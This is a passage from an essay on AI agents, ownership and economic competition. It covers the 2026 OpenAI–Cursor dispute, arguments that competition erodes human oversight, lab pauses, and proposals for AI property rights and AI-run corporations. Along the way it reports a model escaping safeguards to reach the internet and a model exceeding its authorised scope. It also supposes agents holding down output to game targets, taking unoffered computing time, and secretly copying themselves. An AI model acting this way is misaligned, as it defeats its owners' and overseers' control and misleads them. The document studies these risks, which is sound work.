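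OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed but said it would not provide any future models. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell answered that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor users' traffic. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor, Engadget reported.

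According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), Cursor's users could switch to another developer's model, or pay OpenAI directly and connect their own account. A connected account would not work for autocomplete or background agents. OpenAI also recommended that users install Codex, its own coding agent, inside Cursor. A developer that withdraws a model from a deployer can therefore win over some of the deployer's customers.

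OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November, it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, two days after SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build, OpenAI announced a new agreement. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the product, adds the GPT-6 family and strengthens protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, and OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic reports TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its planned stock market listing.

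OpenAI could withdraw its models from a deployer that it did not own and had not accused of misconduct, and SpaceX eventually accepted stricter terms. But the threat was weaker than it looked, because only 5% of Cursor's traffic ran on OpenAI's models. If Cursor lost a tenth of the business that depended on those models, it would lose 0.5% of its total business, compared with 9.5% if 95% of its traffic had run on them.

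Selection will probably favour developers over deployers when one developer's models are far better than the rest, and much less so when several developers sell models of similar quality. If a few developers take most of the gains, their training decisions will affect which traits spread more than the instructions that thousands of deployers write, and a fault in one company's training could reach much of the economy.

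### How competition could wear control down

A right to stop an agent is of little use to an owner who would lose too much by using it. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition will keep increasing that loss. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work. Workers can leave a company that treats them badly, and a government funded by taxes on wages needs a healthy and educated workforce. As AI agents take over the work, people can still vote and choose what to buy, but they lose the influence they had because their work was needed. They also have less influence as customers if they no longer earn wages.

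People can lose control of companies' decisions even if no company wants that, because a firm that keeps people in charge loses business to cheaper and faster rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses of influence to reinforce each other. Companies that depend little on workers may use their profits to lobby for weaker rules, which would leave the government less able to correct them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a similar process. Organisations hand decisions to AI systems to become more efficient, then come to depend on those systems. Eventually people lack the skills to take the decisions back and cannot switch the systems off without great disruption. An owner in this position might still have every legal right over its agents.

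Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why companies may stop checking their agents' work. The cost of having an agent do a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the work falls much more slowly because it depends on human time. They call the usual arrangement, in which a person reviews what an agent does, "dynamically unstable".

Fewer people may also be able to do the checking. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so a company that gives all of it to agents trains no successors for its experts. Meanwhile, the experts record what they know in the data that companies use to train the next agents. AI checkers could make up for the shortage, but Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks.

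Suppose an engineering company sells building plans for $1,000 a set. For each set, running the agent that draws the plans costs $100, and having an engineer check them costs $600. One unchecked set in fifty contains an error that causes $50,000 of damage, an average of $1,000 per unchecked set. The company pays for a fifth of the damage, and its customers and their neighbours bear the rest.

| | Checked | Unchecked |
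|---|---|---|
| Company's profit per set | $300 | $700 |
| Average damage borne by others | $0 | $800 |
| Total gain or loss | $300 | −$100 |

The company more than doubles its profit by not checking, although its unchecked plans do more harm than good. Checking is more profitable only if the company has to bear at least 60% of the damage. If a check cost more than $900, it would be best not to sell the plans, but the company would stop selling them only if it had to bear at least 90% of the damage.

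Catalini and colleagues note that the first AI products to become popular were chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code, all of which produce output people can check in seconds. This fits their theory and also suggests that customers have so far preferred work they can check. A company known for careful checking might be able to charge more for its plans.

### Whether owners would change course in time

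People discussing *Gradual Disempowerment* online replied that if AI systems mostly do as they are told, owners who notice results getting worse can switch to different systems and can ask their own agents what is going wrong. On this view, competition could push people into a bad outcome only if they failed to foresee it.

The reply works well when the owner bears the harm. A hotel company whose agent wastes its money gains by replacing the agent, whatever its competitors do. The reply works badly when the harm is shared. Suppose ten companies of equal size each earn an extra $10 million a year by letting their agents spend without human approval. Each company that does this also causes $15 million of damage, for instance by making prices and supplies unstable, which all ten share equally.

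If only one company brings back human approval, it loses $10 million and avoids only $1.5 million of damage to itself, but if all ten do so, each loses $10 million and avoids $15 million. Every owner can understand this and still keep letting its agents spend freely, much as nobody in Lo and Zhao's model wants to be the one who does the work of restoring only helpful agents. An owner would bring back approval alone only if it bore more than two thirds of the damage it caused.

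Switching also requires a better agent to switch to. If every developer trains its models to maximise sales, a company that replaces one pushy agent may get another. The company also needs people who can run the business during the change, and it will have fewer of them the longer it relies on agents. It could prepare by running a second developer's model in some of its hotels and having staff practise working without any agent. But these precautions cost money every year, so an owner who skips them grows faster until something goes wrong.

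### Pauses and promises in 2026

AI companies did use their control in 2026, even though it set back their own work. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after an internal model got past security safeguards to reach the internet without permission. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI was shelving the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

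OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published on 30 November, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. OpenAI has not quantified the effect on its competitive position, and it has a reason to stress that effect, since the essay asks for standards that would also bind OpenAI's rivals.

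On the same day, Anthropic announced it would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to research how to make later models more capable. Eleven days earlier, the company had raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Having new shareholders did not stop it from accepting a delay. Smaller research projects continued, though, and will make up some of the lost time.

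These decisions came after rival companies had said they also wanted to slow down. In September, Amodei had argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Within nine hours, all four of the biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). A company that expects its rivals to slow down has less to lose by slowing down itself, but carrying out the agreement is harder than reaching it, according to ABC News (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

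Anthropic had moved the other way in February, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, dropped a pledge to pause development. Under that pledge, Anthropic would have paused if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

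Kulveit and colleagues would predict this kind of change. Anthropic kept the power to stop but no longer promised to use it when it might lose its position by stopping. If every developer followed the same rule, nobody would pause in a close race, which is when a pause might be most needed. Yet nine months later Anthropic voluntarily delayed a training run, so dropping the promise did not end its restraint. Rivals still cannot rely on such restraint, because Amodei describes the new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

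Amodei believes that competition can also reward restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made them choose it. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best for the leading company, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to build superintelligence to set an example also gives others a reason to race. Good practices that help a company recruit can spread through competition, but a long pause spreads less easily because it helps rivals who don't pause.

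### Rules that would make control cheaper to use

A rule that applies to every owner lets each one use its control without falling behind. In the example of the ten companies, a rule that restored human approval at all of them would leave each $5 million a year better off. But a company that secretly broke the rule would gain $8.5 million. If auditors had a one-in-four chance of catching it each year, the fine would have to exceed $34 million to deter it, or $17 million if the chance were one in two.

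Amodei proposes a US law with five elements, which Diario TI describes in detail:

- Frontier developers would assess the risks of a new model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, in a system similar to bank supervision.
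- After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop its successors, except for safety work.
- Regulators could stop the training or deployment of models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The proposed wait is about four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. Anthropic describes its own wait as a first step, but the gap would also make sense if a company loses much less by waiting when its competitors have to wait too. Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public, and he compares the law he wants to those for aviation and medicines. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators but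 is voluntary.

OpenAI also wants developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before they pass successive thresholds. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Developers would have to measure perplexity on the same text and allow for the different ways their models divide text into tokens. OpenAI would also use other tests because, even then, two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to run a business if one developer had trained its model much more on such work.

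Both proposals mainly restrict developers. A hotel company could still let a model that had passed every test open hotels without anyone reviewing the plans, so common limits on delegation would have to cover deployers too. A law could require a person to approve any spending above a set amount, cap what an agent may commit its owner to in a day, or make companies show each year that they can operate without their agents. Firms would look for ways around such limits, such as splitting one $5 million purchase into fifty smaller ones. Approval requirements would also leave a person with formal authority but little real authority if they approved 400 purchases a day without understanding them.

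Other rules would reward careful owners directly. Under the certification scheme in *Delegation Rights*, a careful owner's agents could reach customers on platforms, which could refuse a careless rival's agents. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make companies bear the cost of rare but severe failures. If the engineering company had to pay for all the damage its plans caused, each unchecked set would lose it $100 on average, so it would go back to checking. Liability works less well for a disaster that would bankrupt the company, because the company could not pay for all the damage. It also requires victims to show whose agent harmed them.

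Owners can still escape national rules by moving their business abroad, as they can to avoid taxes. In his September essay, Amodei therefore called for both coordination with China on safety and controls on advanced chip exports. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival states to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one of them overwhelming power. That threat might stop a military programme or a giant training run, but a government is unlikely to sabotage an ordinary foreign business, such as a hotel chain, because its agents expand too fast.

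Pacing AI development would also affect selection differently from limiting delegation. If every developer delays its next model by three months, owners have more time to spot problems, but those who delegate without checking their agents' work keep their advantage over those who check. A limit on unsupervised spending reduces that advantage because careless owners must pay for the same checks as everyone else.

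## Why owned agents may come to be given property rights

Ownership of AI agents may not last once they do much of the economy's work. The law once let slaveholders, landlords and husbands take what other people earned, and each of these arrangements eventually ended. Morality and politics were major reasons, but economists have also found cases in which those in control gained by letting the people under them keep some of what they earned. Some writers expect that the owners of AI agents, or at least society as a whole, will also gain if agents keep some of their earnings.

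### Force, rewards and the purchase of freedom

In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued that the best way to motivate a slave depended on the work. Threats of pain produce effort, but they also make people anxious and resentful, which makes their work careless. Slaveholders therefore relied on force mainly where the work was simple and an overseer could easily see how much each slave had done, as in a quarry. For crafts and trade, where care mattered and was hard to monitor, they relied more on rewards.

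Suppose a slave goldsmith working under threat makes jewellery worth 60 coins a year after the cost of his gold and keep. Guarding him costs 15, so his owner gets 45. If he may keep 30 coins a year, he takes more care, needs no guard, and makes jewellery worth 100 after gold and keep, so his owner gets 70. A quarry slave whose blocks an overseer can count would not cut much more stone for a reward, so his owner pays for an overseer instead.

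Roman law provided for such rewards. A slave could own nothing, but a master could let him manage a peculium, a fund that remained the master's property. Slaves used these funds to run shops and lend money, and some of the funds even included other slaves. If the business failed, its creditors could generally claim from the master only what the fund contained and whatever he had taken out of it. The master could take back the whole fund at any time.

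Many slaves used a peculium to save for their freedom. Ronald Findlay's *Slavery, Incentives, and Manumission* (1975) models an owner who chooses how much to spend on supervision and how much on rewards, while the slave saves the rewards until they cover the price of freedom. If the goldsmith saves all 30 coins a year and his price is 450, he can buy himself after 15 years. By then the owner has received 25 coins a year more than he would have obtained by force, and he also gets back every coin the goldsmith kept.

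Yoram Barzel explained in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery* (1977) why a slave might outbid every other buyer for his own freedom. Another master would have to pay for supervision and would still lose something to careless work. A free man working for himself needs no supervisor, so he can be worth more to himself than to any master, and both he and his owner can gain from the sale.

An owner could let an AI agent use part of its budget however it liked in return for good results. This would resemble the Roman peculium, property that a slave managed but the master legally owned. The AI's owner would also keep legal title to everything, so the arrangement would not break a ban on AIs owning property.

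### When men gave wives property

Under coverture, a doctrine of English and American common law, a husband controlled his wife's property and wages. American states gave married women the right to own property and keep their earnings during the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when men still held nearly all the votes. Rick Geddes and Dean Lueck ask why the states did this in *The Gains from Self-Ownership and the Expansion of Women's Rights* (2002).

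Geddes and Lueck argue that a husband lost little under coverture while his wife worked at home, where he could see what she did. As cities and markets grew, women could earn more elsewhere, in work their husbands could not observe. A wife who could not keep her wages had less reason to earn them or to acquire skills, so the whole household lost more. Geddes and Lueck found that wives tended to gain rights to their property and wages earlier in states that were richer and more urban and where girls got more schooling.

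Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt offer another reason in *Women's Liberation: What's in It for Men?* (2009). A man might want to keep power over his own wife but want his daughters, and other men's wives, to have rights. In their model, mothers with more say in the household invest more in their children's education, and a man gains from this when his own children marry. Men may therefore vote to give all wives rights, even though no man would choose to give them to his wife alone.

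Owners of AI agents could end up in a similar position. A hotel company would rather keep everything its own agent earns, but it might like its suppliers' agents to have assets that a court could seize if those agents broke a contract. If enough owners felt this way, they could support property rights for agents in general while giving none to their own.

### The case that unfree agents would hold back growth

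Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib make the economic case for AI property rights in an essay published by Windfall Trust. They consider AI systems that can do human work, plan far ahead and sometimes pursue goals nobody wanted them to have. They argue that keeping such systems as property would slow growth in four ways.

An agent with goals of its own has little reason to work hard or invent anything if its owner takes everything it produces. Owners may also resist inventions, as slaveholders in the American South opposed machines that would have reduced the demand for slaves. Owners keep agents away from some of the most valuable work, too. OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to let its best model do research for Anthropic. An agent that earns no wages also can't use prices to judge where it would be most useful. And an agent with no property has nothing a court can take, so the law can influence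 it only by penalising a person who may have been unable to control it.

Goldstein and Salib would therefore let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm or threaten them. (Salib and Goldstein also argue that rights would make violent conflict between people and AI less likely.)

Much of their evidence is historical. Citing research by Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, they report that the end of Russian serfdom raised national industrial output by 39% to 86% and GDP by nearly 18%. The two economists compared provinces before and after the emancipation of 1861. Serfs made up 0.1% of the rural population in Arkhangelsk and 83% in Mogilev, so emancipation should have changed Mogilev far more.

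A draft of *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2017) estimates that abolition raised industrial output by 48% in an average province, which is within the range that Goldstein and Salib give. Its main result for farming is a 16.5% increase in the grain harvested for each grain sown. It also estimates that Russia's national income would have been about 50% higher by 1913 if the country had freed its serfs in 1820.

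These estimates have changed. An earlier summary, VoxEU's *Serfdom and Russian economic development*, put the industrial gain at 60% and estimated that Russia would have been about twice as rich by 1913 if serfdom had ended earlier. The abstract of the published article, Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018), describes a "significant but partial catch up" by the provinces with many serfs. The research is therefore better evidence that serfdom held Russia back than it is of the size of the effect.

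Goldstein and Salib's other examples are less useful. They note that energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany, and that the roughly 3% of Soviet farmland in private hands produced 40% to 60% of the country's food. Those countries also lacked free prices and private firms, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from workers' lack of freedom. Soviet families also used their private plots largely for vegetables and animals, which produce more per hectare than grain.

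Forced labour has sometimes been productive too. Markevich and Zhuravskaya cite research finding that slaves in the American South produced cotton more efficiently than free workers in India, Egypt, Brazil and the West Indies, although later work attributes this to better varieties of cotton. Output per person in the South fell sharply after abolition, partly because freed people chose to work fewer hours, which made them better off but lowered measured output. Free AI agents might similarly spend some of their time on their own goals. Total output would then rise only if the rest of their work improved enough to make up for that time.

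### What changed for the serfs

Before emancipation, a landlord who saw a good harvest could demand more from his serfs the next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it gives people a reason to hide how much they can produce. Emancipation fixed the payments that former serfs owed, so they could keep whatever else they grew. Markevich and Zhuravskaya find that farm productivity rose only where landlords had been unable to commit to stable demands, which was the case in most provinces.

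Secure ownership of land does not explain the improvement. The later land reform transferred land to village communes, many of which periodically redistributed it among households. This discouraged families from improving their fields. The reform cancelled nearly half of the gain in grain productivity.

An AI agent with goals of its own might respond to a ratchet in the same way. Suppose the hotel company raises its agent's profit target after every good year. If the agent would rather use its computing time for something else, it might hold profits down to keep the target from rising. The company could solve this without giving the agent property by promising to keep the target fixed, if the agent could rely on that promise. But an agent that cannot make contracts cannot enforce a promise, and a peculium is not much better, since the owner can take it back. This supports Goldstein and Salib's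 argument for contract rights more than their argument for property in general.

### Agents that want no reward

A reward makes an agent work better only if the agent wants what the reward can buy. If a developer trains an agent to work just as well for nothing, its owner has no reason to pay it. Slaveholders never had this option, because they could threaten a slave but not change what he wanted.

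Goldstein and Salib expect developers to fall short of this, because nobody knows how to give AI systems exactly the goals their makers intend. They also doubt that owners could compensate with monitoring and penalties, since they think advanced AI systems would be harder and more expensive to watch and punish than people.

How much an owner would pay depends on how much slack the agent has. Suppose the hotel company's agent earns $100 million a year, and the company could halve the agent's slack by letting it use $2 million of that money for its own purposes.

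| Slack without a reward | Income the owner directs without a reward | Income the owner directs with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 million | $93 million |
| 4% | $96 million | $96 million |
| 2% | $98 million | $97 million |
| None | $100 million | $98 million |

The reward is worthwhile only if slack is above 4%, so better training that cut slack would reduce the commercial pressure to pay agents. The lapses that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview were rare, and if that is any guide, owners have little reason to start paying wages yet. The pressure could grow if agents took on long projects whose results nobody could check for years.

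Rewarding agents with computing time could also create the problem it was meant to solve. If a developer found that agents worked harder for this reward, it might train later agents to value computing time more. Those agents would respond better to rewards, but they would also have more reason to take computing time they hadn't been offered.

Two of the four costs depend less on what agents want. Owners can keep even a perfectly obedient agent away from valuable work, but developers already rent their models to almost anyone who pays, so prices guide the use of agents even if the agents earn nothing. OpenAI's threat to cut off Cursor shows that rivalry can interfere with this, though a developer gives up revenue when it refuses a customer. People harmed by an obedient agent would also need compensation, but a law could require its owner to carry insurance without giving the agent any property.

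### Agents that choose to repay

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that rights would change which agents companies build. If AI systems could demand wages, a company that had spent heavily on training one would recover the money only if the system chose to repay it. Companies would therefore have a reason to train systems that wanted to repay them, and Assadi thinks only aligned systems would want to. He notes that Goldstein and Salib take the level of alignment as given, whereas he expects rights to improve it.

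Today a developer can profit even from an agent that would rather keep its earnings, because the law assigns those earnings to the agent's owner. If agents had property rights, developers would lose that protection, and an agent's willingness to repay them would matter more. But an agent that faithfully repaid its developer could still behave badly in other ways, such as by deceiving customers to make its profits.

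The incentive would also be weaker under Goldstein and Salib's version of AI rights. They suggest that developers might receive a share of what their agents earn, so that companies still have a reason to create agents. If the law guaranteed that share, a developer would get paid whether or not its agents would pay voluntarily.

Economic selection could then work against the agents Assadi hopes for. If two equally rich groups of agents both earn 10% a year, but only one pays three percentage points of this to its developers, that group grows at 7% and the other at 10%. After fifty years, the group that pays nothing holds about 80% of their combined wealth. Developers could offset this by training many more of the agents that pay, so the result would depend on whether new agents came mainly from developers or from agents funding their own copies.

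### Why owners might refuse

Goldstein and Salib accept that unfree labour has often been immensely profitable for the people who controlled it. They argue that these profits are part of the problem, because they give a small group the means and the motive to defend a system whose costs fall on everyone else. Such a system can last a long time even if it makes society poorer.

Russian serfdom in its harshest form lasted 212 years. Markevich and Zhuravskaya attribute its end to Russia's defeat in the Crimean War rather than to landlords discovering that free peasants would produce more. Competition between countries could end AI ownership in a similar way. If a country with free agents grew much faster than its rivals, the rivals' governments might overrule the owners. This could take decades, and free agents would have to be clearly more productive.

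Goldstein and Salib also describe their argument as a choice between growth and distribution. In their example, AI agents with rights end up consuming half of all resources, but the economy grows faster, so people eventually have more than they would have had without AI rights. Suppose the economy would grow at 4% a year with unfree agents and 5% with free ones. If the agents took half from the beginning, people would catch up after

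ln 2 / ln (1.05 / 1.04) ≈ 72 years

If free agents raised annual growth from 5% to 10%, an owner who gave up half of today's income to free them would need about 15 years to reach the income they would have had by keeping them. An owner who expected such a loss would have to be either very patient or very confident that growth would reach 10%.

The calculation also depends on the agents' share staying at half. If people's share then fell by another 1% each year, their income would grow at 3.95% in an economy growing at 5%, slightly less than the 4% they would have had with unfree agents, so they would never catch up. Goldstein and Salib would tax large fortunes, whether held by people or AI systems, and redistribute the money. Enough redistribution would stop people's share from falling, but the agents would then keep less of the reward that was supposed to make them productive.

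### Control without ownership

An agent may gain many of the advantages of owning property without owning any. The law professor Shawn Bayern described one way in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A founder sets up a limited liability company with an operating agreement that requires it to act on a program's output. The founder puts money into the company and then resigns as its only member. The program then controls the company, which still owns the money.

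Many states dissolve a company that goes without members for too long, and a court might refuse to recognise the arrangement. Setting up two such companies that own each other might avoid the first problem. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki argued for a ban on companies run by algorithms because he expected them to be most useful to criminals.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a version that keeps human owners. If dozens of agents work together and one breaks the law, it may be impossible to tell which one did it or whom it was working for. To address this liability problem, they would create the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which could own property, make contracts and go to court. AI agents would run it, but identifiable people would have to own it.

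A digital key would let an agent act for the A-corp. The agent holding the main key could give other agents narrower permissions, for example to compare prices without buying anything or to spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check each permission against a public registry. They would not need to know how many agents were involved or whether today's agent was the same as yesterday's.

The owners would normally risk only the money they had put in, much as a Roman master's liability usually stopped at the peculium. They could still take all of the A-corp's profits and close it down. But Arbel and colleagues think that owners of a successful A-corp might prefer to pay its agents "salaries" by letting them use some of its assets for their own goals. Those agents could also use this method to pay the agents they employ. None of these agents would legally own anything, but some could direct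 spending for their own purposes year after year.

Arbel and colleagues expect selection to shape A-corps. If the agent in charge gives broad permissions to another agent with different goals, each has a reason to spend the money before the other does. The A-corp soon can't pay for the computing its agents need. The surviving A-corps would tend to be those whose leading agents share goals or restrict everyone else's access. Users would learn which models run A-corps well, developers would try to build better ones, and agents that cared about their A-corp's success would tend to spread.

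They argue that this makes A-corps easier to govern, because an organisation with consistent goals and something to lose will avoid fines even if none of its agents care about obeying the law. That seems plausible for offences that courts can detect. But the same selection favours A-corps that are good at accumulating resources, and an A-corp whose owners leave the profits in it will outgrow an equally profitable one whose owners take dividends. Liability changes which methods of growth are profitable, but A-corps that prioritise growth can still become more common.

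### The answer to the fear of disempowerment

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that successful A-corps could accumulate so much wealth that people gradually lost control of the economy. They reply that if AI does much of the work, the income may otherwise go to the few companies that own the technology. A-corps would at least hold their assets openly, so governments could tax them and share the proceeds. Taxing AI agents might also do less damage than taxing people, because high taxes lead some people to choose leisure over work, and AI agents may not value leisure.

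Voters would also keep their power over A-corps. They could bar A-corps from critical sectors, require developers to train models in different ways so that agents did not all have the same goals, or let an A-corp grow large only if it had a record of good behaviour. The last rule would affect economic selection most directly, because it would hold back the fastest-growing A-corps until they had built that record.

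This answer works only if voters and governments keep enough influence to pass and enforce such laws, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that this influence may fade. An A-corp would have as much reason as any other company to oppose a limit on its size. Its owners might also oppose the limit, since it would reduce their dividends.

A-corps could still help enforce a ban on agents funding themselves. Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require agents that deal with the public to act through a registered A-corp. If an agent then secretly copied itself to another computer, the copy would have no A-corp and would struggle to find a legitimate seller of computing time. It could still steal computing time or buy it from a seller who didn't check for an A-corp, so Arbel and colleagues also want penalties for businesses that fail to check.

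### What the law allows

US states have mostly moved to rule out AI personhood before anyone could establish it in court. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah barred government bodies from recognising AI, plants, bodies of water or astronomical objects as legal persons.

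These laws barely address companies that AI systems run. A company is already a legal person, so an agent that controls one does not need to be a legal person itself. Corporate law sets some limits. Delaware, for instance, requires a corporation's directors to be human, but limited liability companies can have much more flexible management.

Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would close more of these gaps. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or serving as directors, officers or managers of a company. Legislators in Missouri and Oklahoma have also proposed bans on AI personhood. Under a law like Ohio's proposal, an agent could still advise a hotel company's managers on every decision. If the managers never disagreed with it, the agent would have much the same real authority as it would without the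 law.

Some laws have moved slightly the other way. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which are groups that make decisions through software, often on a blockchain. Arbel and colleagues see these laws as a precedent for A-corps because the laws let digital procedures replace human managers. But the legal person is the organisation, and neither state gives rights to the software.

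In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that lawmakers consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons". The European Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Even *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay that favours letting AI systems own themselves and make contracts, says the idea would probably be very unpopular.

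### What property would change

Property rights would let agents fund themselves, which is the only path of selection that a ban on AIs owning property directly closes. An agent with a bank account could save and invest its income instead of spending it all.

Suppose the hotel company pays its agent $2 million a year, and the agent saves all of it at a return of 8%. After fifty years, the agent has about $1.15 billion. Suppose also that the company started with $1.25 billion and pays out half of its income, so it grows at 4% a year. After the same fifty years, it has about $8.9 billion. The agent would overtake the company after about 104 years, or after about 25 years if returns were 80% and the company paid out the same share.

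An agent that does not die, has no heirs and spends nothing on itself could be more patient than any family, so it could end up with all the capital, as the most patient household does in Becker's model. To stop the agent's savings from outgrowing the company, the government would have to take about 3.7% of those savings every year without taxing the company in the same way.

When a reader asked whether AI systems with property would soon own everything, Salib and Goldstein replied that much depends on whether people remain better than AI at producing some things, at least relative to everything else they could do. They mentioned cost disease, in which services that technology does not make cheaper tend to take up a growing share of spending. If free agents wanted to buy such services from people, some of the agents' wealth would return to people as wages. Assadi doubts that agents would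 want to, and his case for rights does not depend on their doing so.

If agents had property rights, selection among owners would continue, and free agents would join the competition as savers and investors themselves. If granting these rights were optional, owners would pay an agent only when the resulting improvement in its work was worth more than the wages, so companies whose agents worked well without pay would have an advantage over companies that had to pay.
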